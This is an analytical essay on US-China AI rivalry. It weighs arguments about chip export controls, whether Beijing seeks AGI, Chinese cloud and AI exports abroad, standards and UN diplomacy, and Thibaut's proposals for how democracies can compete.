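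Ren has an obvious interest in saying so, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In 2025 Chinese suppliers took 41 percent of their home market, where Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023, but they won much of that share because Washington had barred Nvidia's best products. Their market share is therefore a poor measure of how good Chinese chips are.

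### Compute as a "silver bullet"

Thibaut's second argument in the DeepSeek article was about US politics. She accepted that limiting China's access to compute was "not wrong on its face", but objected that Washington treated it as a "silver bullet" for winning an "AI race". If the country that builds the most computing power first wins everything, then any rule that slows American companies appears to help China. These companies, which profit from having more chips, can use this reasoning to argue against regulation in bad faith. They can also claim that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, justifies the harm from building huge data centres quickly.

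Thibaut wanted the government to set out how it would design, fund and govern AI at home, and to say exactly which capabilities it meant to keep from adversaries and why. Otherwise, she thought, national security would leave no room to discuss other trade-offs.

Thibaut does not name a company or a law to support her claim, and an argument can be sound even if the people making it profit from it. Still, later events partly support her. In September 2026, AP reported, President Trump played down a call by AI leaders to slow development for safety reasons, insisting that the United States keep its lead over China and saying that "whoever wins in AI, wins". This is the crowding-out she described, but here the president used the race to dismiss a request for caution from the AI leaders themselves.

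Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the American AI company Anthropic, made the strongest case for focusing on chips in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Frontier AI needs energy, talent and compute. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and trains far more scientists and engineers. It lags meaningfully only in compute, which depends on equipment that a few American and allied companies make. On this view, concentrating on chips makes sense because they are the only one of these inputs that Washington can restrict.

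The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2026 output.

The figures from late 2026 broadly support Chhabra on the size of the hardware gap, although Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from controls on them. The figures don't settle his disagreement with Thibaut, because he is defending the controls and she is criticising what politicians and companies use them to justify. A government could both restrict chip exports and regulate AI at home. Chan, who comes close to this position, would keep the controls but calls them "only partial solutions"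 and warns against treating them as substitutes for a broader AI policy.

### What Beijing is racing for

The two countries may also want different things from AI, which would weaken the idea of a race. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices rather than to reach AGI, so they care most about cheap models, wide adoption and physical uses such as robots. He cites the 2017 plan and the AI+ programme, and the AI+ targets described earlier do measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is.

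Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, disagrees. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that the party pursues frontier breakthroughs and wide use together, and believes each helps the other. He finds that the 2017 plan included "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed an AGI institute in 2020, and by 2023 the city's official measures called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to seize the advantage in AI.

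Johnson shows convincingly that cities and state-backed laboratories are working towards AGI, but his evidence about the national leadership is weaker. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech on AI, and describes Xi's 2025 remarks as a "tacit endorsement". He also counts official support for "general large models" as support for AGI, although the Chinese word *tongyong* can simply mean "general-purpose", which describes any chatbot. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. The public record is consistent with a government that funds AGI research but sets its national targets for everyday uses of AI.

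If Johnson is right, the chip controls threaten a central aim of the party. In Chan's view they would matter less, because a factory or hospital can often use a model that is several months old. They would still matter, since serving AI to hundreds of millions of people also takes many chips.

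## Selling Chinese AI abroad and shaping its rules

Chinese companies are selling AI in other countries despite a shortage of advanced chips. They offer a wider range of products and services than in the early Digital Silk Road, a change Thibaut describes as a move from "hard" connectivity, such as cables and telecom networks, to "soft" connectivity, which includes training and technical standards.

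She dates the change to October 2023, when Xi used the same two terms in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum. That month, fourteen developing countries agreed to work with China on cloud computing, AI for farming and industry, and digital public services. Beijing also announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which stresses state sovereignty and a bigger role for developing countries in writing the rules. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) describes a similar shift from infrastructure to norms.

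Beijing began adding services and diplomacy to its infrastructure exports before 2023, and it still exports infrastructure. By Thibaut's own figures, China already had 81 agreements on technical standards with 47 countries in 2017. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in August 2026.

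### The layers of the Chinese tech stack

Thibaut uses the term "Chinese tech stack" for the bundle that Chinese companies sell. Its layers run from physical networks up to rules, and she argues that a customer who buys one layer has more reason to also buy the next from China.

| Layer | What the customer gets | Why the next purchase may also be Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Mobile equipment, fibre and submarine cables | The supplier already has staff, contracts and often loans in the country |
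| Cloud and data centres | Storage and computing, often on local soil | Software built for that cloud needs no adapting |
| Applications | City management, digital identity, AI models | Staff know the system, and their data is in its formats |
| Rules and standards | Technical specifications, compliance tools, policy templates | New equipment has to fit what is already there |

Huawei, for instance, had built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks by 2021, which gives it an advantage when an African telecom operator wants cloud services. Policy banks can finance the deal, and overseas Chinese chambers of commerce introduce companies to local buyers and regulators. Thibaut uses "lock-in" to mean that each added layer makes leaving more expensive, because the customer would have to move its data, rewrite software and retrain staff.

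The Saudi Cloud Computing Company, which Alibaba and Saudi Telecom Company set up in Riyadh, shows how this could work. Saudi Telecom owns 55 percent and runs the business, which answers the government's demand for control, but the venture relies on core technology that Alibaba licenses to it. If a ministry moved its records to this cloud and later wanted a chatbot, Alibaba's models would be the easiest to connect. Once the ministry had built public services around them, it would have to replace both the cloud and the chatbot to leave Alibaba.

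Other Saudi organisations have bought from China. The telecom operator Zain KSA signed a cloud agreement with Huawei in 2025, and the AI company SenseTime has a $207 million partnership with the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. But these were separate buyers choosing rival suppliers, so the deals do not show that one purchase led to another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, found both American and Chinese operators in Saudi Arabia. In countries with such a mix, the American companies usually had the larger share by investment value. The kingdom as a whole is therefore not locked in, although a single ministry may be.

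Thibaut's account of lock-in is plausible, but she does not measure how hard it is to switch suppliers. Some customers do leave. TikTok announced in 2021 that it was moving its business outside China from Alibaba's cloud to Amazon's, after pressure from Washington. A government with few engineers of its own would find such a move much harder.

### Open-weight models, local languages and "AI in a box"

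DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This makes Chinese AI attractive to governments that have little money or want to keep data on their own machines. Alibaba's free models can also attract customers to its paid cloud service, an international version of its Bailian platform, where they can use and adapt the company's models without running the hardware themselves.

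Language coverage is another selling point. Thibaut notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, while Meta's Llama 4 supports twelve. Both counts come from the developers and don't measure how well the models handle each language. Still, Qwen3's listed support for Burmese could appeal to a government that wants a chatbot for Burmese speakers.

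Huawei offers customers without large data centres "AI in a box", a ready-made package that works on top of its existing network equipment. Many everyday uses do not need the best chips, so Huawei can supply its own Ascend processors. Its limited chip output probably restricts how many of these systems it can export.

An open-weight model creates little lock-in by itself, because a customer who downloads it can retrain it and move it to an American or local cloud. A box that combines Huawei's chips, software and network creates much more. Open-weight models may still spread Chinese influence. Basu warns that a Chinese model might automatically censor topics such as the right to protest wherever it runs. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that rapid adoption of cheap Chinese models could entrench Chinese standards.

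### What the cloud figures count

As evidence, Thibaut writes that Chinese providers account for 25 percent of data-centre ownership in Brazil, 40 percent in Chile and nearly all of it in Argentina, Mexico and Peru. She puts their share of cloud clusters at 55 percent in Singapore, 57 percent in Indonesia and 100 percent in Thailand, the Philippines and Malaysia.

Her source, *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025), counts "availability zones", each roughly one to three large, connected data centres, rather than measuring market share in individual countries. The count covers only six companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) as of October 2023. A Chinese share of 100 percent therefore means that none of the three American companies had a zone in that country at the time. Some customers there may still have used other clouds,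 since businesses can rent servers in a neighbouring country or from a smaller local provider. Percentages also tend to be extreme in countries with only a few zones.

The figures also go out of date quickly. TeleGeography's *Chinese vs. U.S. Network Infrastructure in Asia, From Cloud to Cables* too found only Chinese cloud regions in Thailand, but reported that all three American companies planned to open regions there within a year.

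In the 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China where the six companies had zones, the American companies had 219 and the Chinese companies had 97. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* puts China further behind by investment value. Eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, had Chinese operators but no American ones, while 26 had American operators but no Chinese ones. Chinese cloud companies are strong in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, but American companies lead in most of the world.

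Lehdonvirta and colleagues also tested why some countries have mostly Chinese zones. Countries that import more from China than from the United States tend to have more of them, while countries with a history of military disputes with either power tend to avoid that power's clouds. Taiwan, for example, imports much more from China than from the United States but had only American zones. They concluded that trade and host governments' own choices explain the pattern better than pressure from Washington or Beijing. Their data come from a single moment, so they cannot establish whether the trade or the cloud zones came first. The result still suggests that buyers have more say than the term "lock-in" implies.

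### How standards add to lock-in

A technical standard specifies how products should work, such as how a camera sends data to a control centre. If a city builds its systems to a Chinese specification, a foreign supplier must adapt its products to compete. Beijing has wanted this advantage for some time, and in a 2021 policy it aimed to make Chinese standards the de facto international ones in priority technologies.

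Thibaut reports that China has 108 standards agreements with 65 partners, but describes them in two ways. One passage describes them as deals that tie finance for railways and other large projects to Chinese standards. Another describes them as cooperation agreements with national and regional standards bodies and international organisations, 57 of them with Belt and Road countries. The second description is more detailed and probably correct. An agreement between two standards bodies may only help them recognise each other's rules, and Thibaut does not say how many of the 108 concern AI. The total therefore indicates how wide China's network is, but not how many countries must use Chinese AI standards.

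Chinese companies also work through international standards bodies. SenseTime reportedly takes part in more than 80 standards organisations in China and abroad, and has led the drafting of over 200 standards in fields such as facial recognition. A company that helps write an international standard can have compatible products ready early, but its competitors can then build to the same standard. This leaves customers less locked in than private specifications that only one supplier supports.

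### Diplomacy at the United Nations and beyond

China promotes its approach to AI mainly through the United Nations, where developing countries have a majority. In July 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capabilities. That December, China and Zambia formally set up a Group of Friends to promote the same goal. China also worked with the G77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, in the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. In 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to lead on AI rules.

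Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. It backs the UN as the main channel for AI governance and proposes common standards for AI and computing power. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi launched it on July 17, 2026, with 29 members, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*.

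Diplomacy can help sales fairly directly. China already requires AI developers to register their models and control what they generate. If another country copied those rules, Chinese companies would have practice in meeting them, while American companies would face new costs. Wong and Fedasiuk expect American companies to suffer if Chinese rules spread. Training courses also introduce officials to Chinese products and suppliers.

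Two Chinese academics disagree about how far this is WAICO's purpose. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University told Eco-Business that it could give Chinese companies a "first-mover advantage" and turn separate commercial projects into a lasting network. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said China's concern about the digital divide is genuine, and called the idea that China would use training to impose its values a "far-fetched fantasy". Both could be right, since useful training can also win customers for Chinese companies.

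Thibaut thinks Washington has only partly understood this approach. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published its own AI action plan, promising to export complete packages of American AI. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, she welcomed the recognition that such packages matter but objected that the plan treated partners mostly as customers or obstacles. The administration wanted to counter China in international bodies while cutting the State Department staff who knew how those bodies worked. She argued that China's advantage comes from using technology and diplomacy to reinforce each other.

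Later events mostly support her. Basu reports that the United States began 2026 by leaving the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which worked on digital rights and training. It leads its own coalition, Pax Silica, but that group focuses on securing supplies of chips, minerals and energy. However, American cloud companies came to lead in most countries without the kind of diplomacy she recommends. Diplomacy may matter most where the American product is too expensive or no American company has made an offer.

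### Whether purchases bring political support

Thibaut suggests that countries with Digital Silk Road projects may become more receptive to Chinese positions at the UN. Her main evidence is *Hidden Strings Attached?* (2022), by Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner. They studied China's "other official finance", which is state lending on more commercial terms than aid. Countries that received more of it voted more like China in the General Assembly. The link was strongest among democracies, possibly because elected leaders can take credit for visible projects, such as Ghana's Bui dam.

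Causation could also run the other way, with China lending more to governments that already agree with it. Another study Thibaut cites, by Zara Albright, found that Latin American governments whose UN votes differed from Washington's were more inclined to borrow from China. Raess and his colleagues tried to rule out reverse causation with instrumental variables, which are factors that change how much finance a country receives but are assumed to have no other connection to its votes. Their result held up, which makes a causal effect more likely if that assumption is true.

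Even so, the study offers little evidence about AI. Its data cover 2000 to 2014, before the Digital Silk Road began. The finance it examined paid for projects such as dams and ports, whose political effects may differ from those of a cloud contract.

There is little direct evidence on whether China's customers support it more than other countries do. Every UN member accepted the 2024 resolution, so it can't be used to compare them. Thibaut names Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam, Serbia and Cuba as frequent supporters of China on AI, but gives no voting records. Of these six, only Nigeria and Cuba are among the 28 members she lists for the Group of Friends.

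The Philippines is a clear counterexample, since all of its cloud zones were Chinese in the 2023 count, yet it joined Pax Silica. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries were using Chinese AI products selectively without endorsing Beijing's new institutions. WAICO now has 29 members, which qualifies that judgement, but that is still few compared with the 134 countries in the G77.

### Weak points and the draft export controls

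Thibaut lists several reasons why China's approach may not last. Two are debt and weak oversight of surveillance systems, both discussed earlier. A third is dependence, as in Tanzania, where a Chinese-financed broadband network improved connections, but local firms got mostly low-value work and few Tanzanians learned to run it. Distrust is another, and India has banned dozens of Chinese apps on security grounds. Some Chinese systems also fit poorly with local laws and customs. Most of these problems come from the same features that attract buyers. For example, a complete package from one supplier is quick to install partly because local companies do so little of the work.

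On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

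The draft would not restrict today's open-weight models, so China's existing offer to developing countries would largely survive. It would affect future models more. Two weeks before the announcement, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If restricted models need a licence to run abroad, governments that want the best Chinese AI in their own data centres may have to wait for Beijing's approval or connect to servers in China. That would weaken one of China's main selling points, the promise that customers can keep control of their data and systems.

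### Thibaut's proposals for democracies

Thibaut advises democracies to compete by making a better offer rather than opposing China "forum by forum". Many governments choose Chinese suppliers because they deliver quickly and bring financing, so she wants faster pilot projects and more development finance. She favours blended finance, in which public funds cover some of the risk to attract private investors. She also wants democracies to train officials and engineers in partner countries, and to sell systems in parts that work with other companies' products, so that customers can switch suppliers.

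Thibaut thinks most governments want AI for jobs and public services, so she advises Western officials to talk about farming, health care and economic growth. She says appeals to "safety" or "democratic values" alone persuade fewer partners. She also proposes a "Digital Commons Fund" to support civil society and local technology.

Thibaut's proposals combine a better offer with some of the diplomatic rivalry she warns against. She recommends "strategically countering" China's influence in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecom agency, and lists other bodies where democracies should coordinate against it. She also calls UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, a neutral forum, after citing it as one of the platforms that China helps to shape.

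Her report draws on *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (October 2025), by Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. The CNAS paper starts from the contest with China, while Thibaut starts from what the buying country wants. The CNAS framing may appeal more to American politicians, who would have to approve the money, but Thibaut's is more likely to appeal to partner governments, many of which do not want to choose a side.

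Funding is the hardest part of her plan. She acknowledges that the G7's infrastructure programme is still underfunded compared with the Belt and Road, but does not estimate what a competitive offer would cost. Training and better diplomacy are relatively cheap, but they will not win many contracts if only the Chinese supplier offers a loan.
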